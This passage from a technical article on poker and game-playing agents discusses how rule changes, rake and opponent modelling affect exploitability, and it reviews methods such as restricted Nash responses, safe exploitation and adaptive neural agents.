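A deck with different cards leaves the payoff for each deal alone but changes how often each deal occurs. Let $P(c)$ be the old probability of deal $c$, which includes both players' private cards and all the shared cards, and let $Q(c)$ be the new one. The total variation distance between them is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other:

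$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_c|P(c)-Q(c)|$$

For any two strategies, let $w(c)$ be player 1's average result on deal $c$, and let $\Delta$ be the difference between the highest and lowest possible payoffs. Moving probability from one deal to another changes the overall average by at most $\Delta$ times the amount moved, so

$$\Big|\sum_c\big(Q(c)-P(c)\big)\,w(c)\Big|\le\Delta\cdot\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

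The right-hand side takes the place of $d$, and the agent's exploitability rises by at most $2\Delta\cdot\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$.

With stacks of 200 big blinds, a player can win or lose 200 in a hand, so $\Delta=400$. If the deals differ by 1%, exploitability can rise by at most 2 × 400 × 0.01 = 8 big blinds per hand. That limit is more than ten times the 0.75 big blinds per hand that a player loses by always folding. If players alternate seats, the average game value is 0 with either deck, which halves the limit to 4 big blinds per hand, still more than five times the loss from folding.

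Even a small change to the deck can affect far more than 1% of deals. A hand played to the end uses 9 of the 52 cards, so if one card is missing, it would have appeared in 9/52, or about 17%, of deals. The limit is then about 138 big blinds per hand. A limit of 1 mbb/g would require the two sets of deals to differ by no more than about one part in 800,000.

The limit is loose because it allows for an opponent who turns a 200-big-blind loss into a 200-big-blind win on every affected deal. Real pots are usually much smaller, and a missing card probably does far less harm, but measuring that harm would require a best-response calculation for the new deck. *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games* (2014) makes this kind of limit somewhat tighter by working through the game tree and keeping errors in payoffs separate from errors in probabilities. In its example, a payoff difference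 of 1 that chance makes possible only half the time adds 0.5 to the error instead of 1.

### Adding actions or information

The limits for payoffs and decks compare the same strategies in two games, so they don't cover new actions, which have no payoffs in the old game. Suppose Rock-Paper-Scissors gains a fourth action, Dynamite, which wins 100 points against the other three and ties with itself. A perfect player now always chooses Dynamite, but an agent still playing its old equilibrium strategy never does, so it can lose 100 points every time. None of the old payoffs has changed, so $d=0$, yet the agent's exploitability has risen from 0 to 100 and would be higher still with a larger prize.

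Poker bots that solved a simplified game had no computed response when an opponent bet an amount the simplified game left out. The same problem arises when the stacks grow. If they double from 100 big blinds to 200, the old strategy doesn't specify a response to a bet of 150, and a player can lose twice as much in a hand.

Taking actions away from the opponent can't make the agent's worst-case result worse, since the opponent has fewer ways to hurt it. But it can raise the agent's exploitability, because a perfect player in the agent's position might now do better. Suppose the opponent in Rock-Paper-Scissors can no longer play Rock. An agent that plays each action a third of the time still breaks even against every reply, but a perfect player would choose Rock a third of the time and Scissors two thirds, and would average at least 1/3 of a point. The agent's exploitability has therefore risen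 to 1/3, even though it loses no more than before. If the agent loses some of its own actions, for example because shorter stacks make its planned bets impossible, its designers must decide what it should do instead.

Extra information gives an opponent new strategies without changing any action or payoff. Suppose a light shows the opponent whether the agent has chosen Rock. If the agent plays each action a third of the time, the opponent can answer Rock with Paper and anything else with Scissors. The opponent then wins every game in which the agent plays Rock and half of the others, and never loses, so it gains an average of 2/3 of a point per game. A perfect player would never play Rock and would choose Paper a third of the time and Scissors two thirds, which limits the average loss to 1/3. The agent's exploitability is again 1/3, but here its worst-case result has also fallen, from 0 to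 −2/3.

### Rake

Casinos and online poker sites usually keep a small share of each pot, called rake. The players' results then add up to less than zero, so the game is no longer zero-sum and two perfect players can both lose money.

An agent that has solved the game without rake keeps part of its guarantee. If it pays at most $c$ in rake per hand, its worst-case average falls by at most $c$, whatever the opponent does. However, some of its actions may now be mistakes. Without rake, calling a final bet of 100 chips into a pot of 100 is worth the same as folding if a third of such bets are bluffs and the agent's hand beats only those. If the house takes 5% of the 300-chip final pot from the winner, a successful call wins 185 chips instead of 200, and the average becomes

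$$\tfrac13\times185-\tfrac23\times100=-5$$

Folding is now better by 5 chips, but the agent still calls some of the time.

Solving the game again with rake included is harder to justify, because CFR's guarantee relies on the players' payoffs summing to zero. *Regret Minimization in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Gibson, 2013) gives an example of a game where they don't, in which neither player has positive regret, yet one player's average strategy does worse than another of that player's strategies against every reply. Equilibria are also somewhat less appealing in such games, because different equilibria can give a player different payoffs and an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a fixed value against every opponent.

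Gibson also proves that the damage is limited if the payoffs nearly cancel. Suppose the two players' payoffs always sum to between $-\delta$ and $\delta$, and each player's average regret is at most $\varepsilon$. Then neither player can gain more than

$$2(\varepsilon+\delta)$$

by leaving CFR's average strategies. Rake only ever removes money, so the sum is never positive. One of the two $\delta$ terms in the proof then drops out, leaving $2\varepsilon+\delta$. If the house takes at most 1 big blind per hand, even a perfectly converged solution could leave a player able to gain 1,000 mbb/g. That is more than the cost of always folding, so the theorem can't show that a solution is good.

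The experiments are more encouraging. Gibson reports that CFR can come very close to equilibrium in two-player games that aren't zero-sum. Researchers have also changed the payoffs of limit hold'em to make CFR produce more aggressive strategies, which beat top professionals at the ordinary game. However, those match results don't show how exploitable the strategies were.

### Testing poker programs under new rules

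Kejriwal, Thomas and Li (2026), in *Characterizing Robustness of Strategies to Novelty in Zero-Sum Open Worlds*, tested what rule changes do to fixed strategies. Ten programs played one another at heads-up hold'em, with 1,000 hands for each pair. They then played again under each of five changes:

- The players exchange hands before the showdown.
- The order of the hands changes, so that a high card might beat a full house.
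- The order of the cards changes, so that a 5 might beat an ace.
- The deck contains only tens and higher cards.
- Players may only call or fold before the first shared cards appear, or only go all-in or fold once they have.

The researchers scored each match by a player's final share of the chips. They measured the impact of a rule change as how far this share moved on average, in either direction. Exchanging hands had an impact of about 0.09, enough to turn an even match into one that ends 59% to 41%. Allowing only all-in or fold after the first shared cards had an impact of about 0.07. The other three changes had much smaller impacts.

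These numbers provide little evidence about programs close to equilibrium, because most of the ten followed simple rules. One doubled the previous bet whenever it had enough chips, another called almost everything, and a third acted at random. One of the two most elaborate programs finished with only 24% of the chips against the random player under the normal rules. Kejriwal and colleagues describe the random player as the most robust on average, but their robustness score is a program's average share of the chips under the new rules, so it reflects winning as well as stability.

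The experiment also didn't measure exploitability. All ten programs kept playing as if the old rules applied, so none adjusted its play to exploit the others' mistakes. If a high card beats a full house, a program that bets heavily with full houses may do no worse than before against another program that does the same. An opponent who knew the new ranking could call with high cards and win. So the small effect of the new rankings doesn't show that they are harmless.

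Only about 1 in 22,000 ordinary deals uses none of the cards below ten, so the total variation distance between the ordinary deck and the deck of tens and higher is almost 1, the highest possible. At that distance, the worst-case limit for changed decks rules out no result, yet the average result among these ten programs changed little.

Chance also affects the impact score. The score counts increases and decreases alike, so luck alone would make it positive even if the programs played twice under the same rules. Kejriwal and colleagues don't report a same-rules comparison, so the smallest impacts are hard to interpret.

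A larger experiment used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. The game isn't zero-sum, but its payoffs are easy to change. Thirty strategies played under 20 new sets of payoffs. Multiplying every payoff by 100 left the relative results identical, even though some payoffs rose by 990 points, so the size of $d$ is meaningful only after allowing for scale. Several changes that reversed the order of the payoffs had large effects. When cooperating became the better choice in every round, the more cooperative strategies did best.

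### Planning for uncertain rules

Instead of hoping that a strategy survives a change, designers can prepare it for a range of possible games. Research on robust Markov games takes this approach. In a Markov game, the players move through a series of states, and their actions and chance determine the next one. In the robust version, the probabilities of the next state can be anything within a set distance of their expected values. Zhou and Wei (2026), in *Toward Online Robust Zero-Sum Markov Games with Function Approximation*, define the value of actions $a$ and $b$ in state $s$ as

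$$Q(s,a,b)=r(s,a,b)+\min_{P\in\mathcal U(s,a,b)}\mathbb E_{s'\sim P}\,[V(s')]$$

where $r$ is the immediate reward, $V(s')$ is the value of the next state, and $\mathcal U$ is the set of allowed probabilities. The agent therefore plans for the worst opponent and the worst allowed probabilities together.

This caution lowers the agent's average reward when the expected probabilities turn out to be right. Suppose one action leads to a state worth 1 with probability 60% and otherwise to a state worth 0, while another ends the game immediately with a reward of 0.55. The first is better on average, at 0.60. But if the probability could be as low as 50%, its worst-case average is 0.50, so a robust agent takes the 0.55.

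Zhou and Wei propose a learning algorithm and prove limits on how far its results fall short of the robust game value over many rounds of play. They point out that this doesn't prove the players' strategies are an approximate equilibrium, because the strategies can together achieve a good value even if one player could gain by switching. Their experiments are small. Their method wouldn't apply directly to poker, because it assumes that both players know the current state, and it covers changes in the probabilities but not new actions.

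### Solving again, or training on many variants

A program with a stored strategy, such as Slumbot, can't adjust to new rules during play, so its developer has to solve the new game first. A program that computes its strategy during play can put the new stacks, bet sizes or rake into its solver. If it searches to the end of the hand, the solver uses the correct payoffs throughout.

Programs that stop earlier also rely on value networks that learned what positions were worth under the old rules, and a longer search can't correct those estimates. If straights beat full houses, the solver would have the right payoffs for hands that end within its search but the wrong values for all the others. Safe re-solving wouldn't remove the error either, since it protects the agent by limiting each opposing hand to an earlier value. If that value comes from the old game, the limit may be wrong for the new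 one.

Provost and colleagues say that GTO Wizard AI can handle different stack sizes, rake, antes (forced bets by every player) and tournaments. Their published benchmark doesn't test this, because every hand starts with 200 big blinds under the standard competition rules. ReBeL's developers also trained it for many stack sizes but measured its exploitability at only one, so neither evaluation confirms that the program plays well across stack sizes.

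In Go, KataGo's developers trained one network on several board sizes and many sets of rules, including different numbers of points given to White for moving second. This variety matters because a small change in scoring can reverse the result of a close game. If White receives one point fewer, a half-point win becomes a half-point loss, and the payoff drops from 1 to −1, so $d=2$. The general limit is then 4, which is more than any strategy could lose.

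Training on many variants teaches a network to adjust to new rules, but it doesn't remove weaknesses that the variants share. For example, the ring-capturing adversary beat KataGo on boards of several sizes.

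## What does an agent risk by adapting to its opponent?

An agent that adapts to a weak opponent can win much more than an equilibrium strategy would, but it also becomes exploitable. If it misjudges the opponent, or the opponent changes, it can lose more than it could have gained. Several methods limit this loss. The most direct is to calculate the exploitability of each new strategy before the agent plays it, which is practical only in small games.

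### What equilibrium play leaves behind

An equilibrium strategy profits only from mistakes that lose money against equilibrium play, and many mistakes don't. *AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) calculates how much an equilibrium strategy and a best response each win from simple opponents in Kuhn poker, which uses a three-card deck. The table gives some of the results in chips per hand.

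| Opponent | Equilibrium strategy | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Folder: never bets or calls | 0.144 | 1.000 |
| Maniac: bets every Jack and King, calls with every Queen | 0 | 0.250 |
| Nit: bets and calls only with a King | 0 | 0.250 |

The nit never bluffs, so an agent with a Queen should always fold to its bets. The equilibrium strategy still calls some of them to guard against bluffs.

### When the model is wrong

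To do better, an agent can build a model of its opponent from recorded hands and compute a best response to that model. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) did this for seven limit hold'em programs, typically using 5 million hands to model each one. Each response then played against all seven programs and a near-equilibrium strategy. The table shows some of the results in mbb/g.

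| Strategy | Against its target | Worst result against another program | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to A60 | 2,170 | −701 | −142 |
| Response to A80 | 1,048 | −557 | −148 |
| Response to PsOpti4 | 137 | −231 | −129 |
| Near-equilibrium strategy | No target | 17 | 56 |

A60 is a very weak program, yet it beat every response except the one computed against it. Even small differences between opponents mattered. S1239 and S1399 differed only in how long their solver had run, but against S1239, the response computed for S1399 won only 75 mbb/g, while the response computed for S1239 won 106.

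*Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sun, 2016) proves that small enough errors in a model of the opponent do little harm. If every probability in the model is within $\delta$ of the true one, the agent's average result differs from its prediction by at most $MN\delta$, where $M$ is the largest payoff and $N$ is the number of actions. But in a game with several decisions, $N$ is the number of complete plans for playing the game. Even Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, has so many plans that the bound is useless.

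### Playing badly on purpose

The limit also depends on the opponent playing roughly the same way throughout. Ganzfried and Sun describe an opponent who plays very cautiously at first, waits for the agent to adapt, and then becomes aggressive.

An opponent can set such a trap without losing points on average. Suppose an agent in Rock-Paper-Scissors+ plays its equilibrium strategy for 100 games while it studies an opponent who always plays Rock, which breaks even on average against that strategy. When the agent then switches to always playing Paper, the opponent switches to Scissors and wins 2 points per game until the agent reacts.

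*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, 2026) tested an opponent of this kind in Leduc hold'em. The opponent first played badly, then switched to a best response to the agent's adapted strategy. An agent with no limit on its exploitability lost an average of 1.25 chips per hand over the 800-hand match. Its expected loss peaked at 3.24 chips per hand.

### Trusting the model only partly

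Johanson and colleagues proposed the restricted Nash response as a compromise. The solver assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability $p$ and otherwise plays freely, and that the agent can't tell which. The solution is an equilibrium strategy when $p=0$ and a best response to the model when $p=1$.

Let $G$ be the agent's gain, meaning its average winnings against the model above the game value, and let $E$ be its exploitability. The solver then chooses the strategy with the highest value of

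$$p\,G-(1-p)\,E$$

In Rock-Paper-Scissors+, if the model is an opponent who always plays Rock, the solutions are:

| $p$ | Rock / Paper / Scissors | Gain | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | 40% / 40% / 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.8 | 40% / 60% / 0% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Above 0.8 | 0% / 100% / 0% | 1 | 2 |

The middle strategy gets 60% of the best response's gain with 20% of its exploitability. A simpler compromise is to toss a biased coin before each game to choose between the equilibrium strategy and always playing Paper. At the same exploitability of 0.4, this would gain only 0.2.

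Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy with the same exploitability or less gains more against the model. If one did, it would have a higher value in the formula above, and the solver would have chosen it. The formula also limits exploitability. An equilibrium strategy has a value of at least 0, so the solution must too, and therefore

$$E\le\frac{p}{1-p}\,G$$

The limit equals the gain when $p=0.5$ but is 19 times the gain when $p=0.95$. Ganzfried and Sun report that typical choices for $p$ are 0.95 and 0.99. The formula alone gives only a weak guarantee at those values, but restricted responses can still win nearly as much as a full best response while being significantly less exploitable.

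Li and Huang calculated restricted responses in Leduc to opponents whose strategies the solver knew exactly. Against an opponent that called too often, $p=0.5$ achieved 46% of the best response's gain with 6% of its exploitability. For every opponent they plotted, exploitability stayed below 0.06 chips per hand when $p$ was 0.3 or less. The most exploitable strategy, at 3.01 chips per hand, was the full best response to the opponent closest to equilibrium. Many actions are almost equally good against such an opponent, and a best response always plays the best one, even if the gain is tiny.

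Ganzfried and Sun consider the method too cautious, because it prepares for an opponent who knows the agent's strategy and plays perfectly against it. They would prefer to prepare for opponents who differ only slightly from the model. That would suit an opponent whose strategy is hard to estimate, but not one who deliberately misleads the agent in order to exploit it.

### Trusting the model only where there is evidence

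Using a single value of $p$ means trusting every part of the model equally. But a model built from observed hands may have thousands of examples of common situations and none of rare ones, where the program has to guess. *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) demonstrates the problem in limit hold'em, using a model in which the opponent always calls in situations where it has never been observed. With fewer than 100,000 observed hands, raising $p$ made the agent more exploitable and also reduced its winnings from the real opponent.

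More data didn't always help. A million hands of the opponent playing against itself were useless, because the opponent never reached some parts of the game that the agent's new strategy could lead to. A million hands against a program that never folds, and calls or raises at random, worked much better because that program forced the opponent into more situations.

Johanson and Bowling's data-biased response sets $p$ separately at each information set, based on the amount of evidence there. For example, $p$ could be 0 where the agent has never seen the opponent act and rise towards 1 as observations accumulate. Where $p$ is 0, the solver allows the opponent to do anything, so a bad guess about the opponent's play there can't affect the result. Johanson and Bowling report that the method performs well even with very limited data. The method still can't detect whether the opponent has changed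 strategy since the agent collected the data.

### Risking only what the opponent has given away

Restricted responses allow the agent to lose on average if the model is wrong. Safe exploitation, which Ganzfried and Sandholm studied in a 2015 paper, aims to avoid even that over a whole match. The agent keeps a budget $k$, which starts at 0, and in each game it may use any strategy whose exploitability is at most $k$. If it plays $\sigma_t$ in game $t$ and the opponent plays $b_t$, the budget becomes

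$$k_{t+1}=k_t+u_1(\sigma_t,b_t)-v$$

The budget can't fall below 0, because a strategy with exploitability of at most $k_t$ averages at least $v-k_t$ against any opponent. Adding up the changes over $T$ games shows that the agent's total expected winnings are at least $Tv$, which is what an equilibrium strategy guarantees, so an opponent who plays badly and then punishes the agent can only win back what they lost.

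The budget counts expected winnings, so a lucky win adds nothing. It grows only when the opponent makes a mistake that costs chips against the agent's current strategy. The folder in Kuhn poker adds about 0.144 chips per hand against equilibrium play. The maniac and the nit add nothing, so the agent can never start exploiting them, although a best response would win 0.25 chips per hand from either. Opponents in Rock-Paper-Scissors+ also add nothing, so the agent can never start exploiting them either.

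The guarantee requires a two-player zero-sum game. The agent must know the game value, the exploitability of each strategy it considers, and what the opponent did. In poker, folded cards usually stay hidden, so the agent can't always tell whether a fold was a mistake. To keep the guarantee, it has to assume the least favourable explanation, which makes the budget grow more slowly.

### Exploiting an opponent during search

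Computing restricted responses normally requires solving the whole game. In *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021) introduce continual depth-limited restricted Nash response (CDRNR), which computes them during play with a search that stops early and uses a value function.

Ordinary depth-limited programs use a gadget game at the start of each search to keep exploitability from rising. CDRNR allows a rise in exchange for a gain, so it has to measure the rise accurately. Milec and colleagues show that ordinary gadget games do not measure it accurately. In their example, player 2 sees whether a coin is red or green and places it heads up or tails up. Player 1 sees neither the color nor the side and chooses to play or quit. Quitting is the equilibrium choice and scores 0, while playing loses an average of 3 against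 the best reply.

- The re-solving gadget puts the cost at 3.5. It counts both ways of placing the red coin as profitable for player 2, who can really use only one of them.
- The maxmargin gadget puts the cost at 2, because player 2 picks only the single most profitable situation and the others drop out.

An overestimate makes the agent exploit its opponent too little, and an underestimate makes it more exploitable than intended. Milec and colleagues' solution, the full gadget, keeps every part of the game that the agent has already searched. Wherever the opponent could have left the actual path of play, the value function supplies the result. Each search is therefore larger than the last, which is manageable in poker but not in long games such as Stratego. Nobody has found an accurate gadget whose size stays constant.

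With the full gadget, CDRNR's exploitability is at most $pG/(1-p)$, where $G$ is the gain, plus terms for errors in the solver and the value function. Milec and colleagues tested it in Leduc hold'em on opponents produced by stopping CFR early. With $p=0.5$ the first term equals the gain, but the measured exploitability rarely reached a tenth of the gain. CDRNR could win more than twice as much as the best equilibrium strategy against each opponent while remaining almost unexploitable. With an approximate value function in place of the exact one, exploitability sometimes exceeded the gain when the opponent was close to equilibrium.

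They also played full no-limit hold'em against Slumbot, but only with a version that trusts its model of the opponent completely. Given Slumbot's actual strategy as the model, this version won 1,774 ± 137 mbb/g. GTO Wizard AI, which doesn't adapt to its opponents, beat Slumbot by 194 mbb/g. The result shows how much an agent can gain from a correct model, but not how much of that gain it could keep while limiting its own exploitability.

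### Checking each strategy before playing it

Li and Huang's method, confidence-scheduled restricted responses (CS-RNR), sets a limit on exploitability and checks every strategy against it:

1. The agent starts with an equilibrium strategy and counts the opponent's actions in groups of similar situations.
2. It looks for frequencies that are clearly different from equilibrium play. Under the assumptions of its statistical test, the chance of any false alarm during the match is at most 5%.
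3. It builds a model that assumes the smallest difference consistent with the data.
4. It computes restricted responses to the model, trying higher values of $p$ step by step.
5. It calculates each response's exploitability with an exact best response, and plays only a strategy that is within the limit.

The agent's expected loss per hand, relative to the game value, therefore never exceeds the limit, apart from a small error in the calculated game value. The proof relies on an exact measurement of the strategy the agent actually plays. A wrong model can reduce the agent's winnings but can't push the expected loss above the limit. However, the limit applies to each hand separately, so losses can add up. At 0.15 chips per hand, the expected loss could reach 120 chips over 800 hands, whereas safe exploitation would allow no expected loss over the match.

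Li and Huang tested the method in Leduc against 24 opponents, half with one or two obvious blunders and half with slight errors throughout the game. The table shows the average gain over the last fifth of 800 hands and the highest exploitability of any strategy used, both in chips per hand.

| Method | Gain | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the opponent's true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
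| Coin toss between equilibrium and a best response to the model | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response, $p$ fixed at 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| CS-RNR, limit of 0.15 | 0.209 | 0.150 |

Fixing $p$ at 0.5 worked almost as well here, but didn't guarantee staying within the limit. In a test on six of the opponents, fixing $p$ at 0.7 led to an exploitability of 0.248. Li and Huang list the equilibrium strategy's gain as 0, but that strategy can also profit from outright blunders, so adapting may help less than these figures suggest.

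Against the opponent that set a trap, CS-RNR lost only 0.009 chips per hand, compared with 1.25 without the limit. But its caution often keeps it from adapting. In 800 hands, it adapted to only one of the 12 opponents that made slight errors, and in 5,000 hands, to seven. In a larger version of Leduc, it won nothing extra from three opponents whose blunders were worth at least 1.30 chips per hand, because the situations where they blundered came up too rarely.

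The exact check takes about 3 milliseconds in Leduc, but it is impossible in no-limit hold'em, so the method can't yet protect an agent there.

### Agents that learn to adapt

Two other systems from 2026 train a neural network to recognise an opponent's habits from earlier hands and respond to them. StratFormer, by Caen and colleagues, first learns to predict opponents' actions while playing an equilibrium strategy. It then trains on a blend of the equilibrium strategy and the best response to each opponent, giving the best response more weight when the opponent is more exploitable.

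Caen and colleagues tested StratFormer in Leduc against 12 opponents that it hadn't met in training. On the same deals, it won on average 0.106 big blinds per hand more than the equilibrium strategy. Most of that advantage came from one very aggressive opponent, against which it won 0.821 more. It did worse than the equilibrium strategy against four opponents. The largest shortfall, 0.171, came against one that called slightly too often, probably because StratFormer bluffed too much.

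StratFormer did only 0.05 big blinds per hand worse than the equilibrium strategy against an equilibrium player. This is some evidence that it is safe, but it gives only a lower bound on its exploitability. Caen and colleagues also argue that learning the best response to an equilibrium player moves the agent back towards equilibrium. But there are usually many best responses to an equilibrium player, and some of them are highly exploitable.

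AlphaExploitem, Murgoci and colleagues' agent, trains against earlier versions of itself and a set of deliberately flawed players. The table shows its average winnings in chips per hand. The last column averages the paper's best-response figures for each group of opponents.

| Game and opponents | Equilibrium strategy | AlphaExploitem | AlphaExploitem without earlier hands | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
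| Kuhn, seen in training | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, new | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.20 |
| Leduc, seen in training | 0.41 | 1.10 | 0.54 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, new | 0.53 | 1.16 | 0.52 | 1.92 |

Most of the agent's improvement over equilibrium play disappears when it can't see earlier hands, so it seems to be adapting to each opponent. Against new opponents, it still wins at least half as much as a best response would.

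Its safety, like StratFormer's, is inferred from play against an equilibrium strategy. It loses slightly to that strategy in Leduc. No opponent in either evaluation observed the agent's play and tried to lure it into a mistake. The closest was a Kuhn player that switched between the maniac and folder strategies every 50 hands, regardless of what the agent did.

Neither paper reports its agent's exact exploitability, though both use games small enough to calculate it. For a fixed record of earlier hands, the network plays an ordinary Kuhn or Leduc strategy, and a best-response program could calculate that strategy's exploitability in milliseconds. Repeating this for different records would show how exploitable the agent becomes as it adapts, and which records an opponent would want to create.
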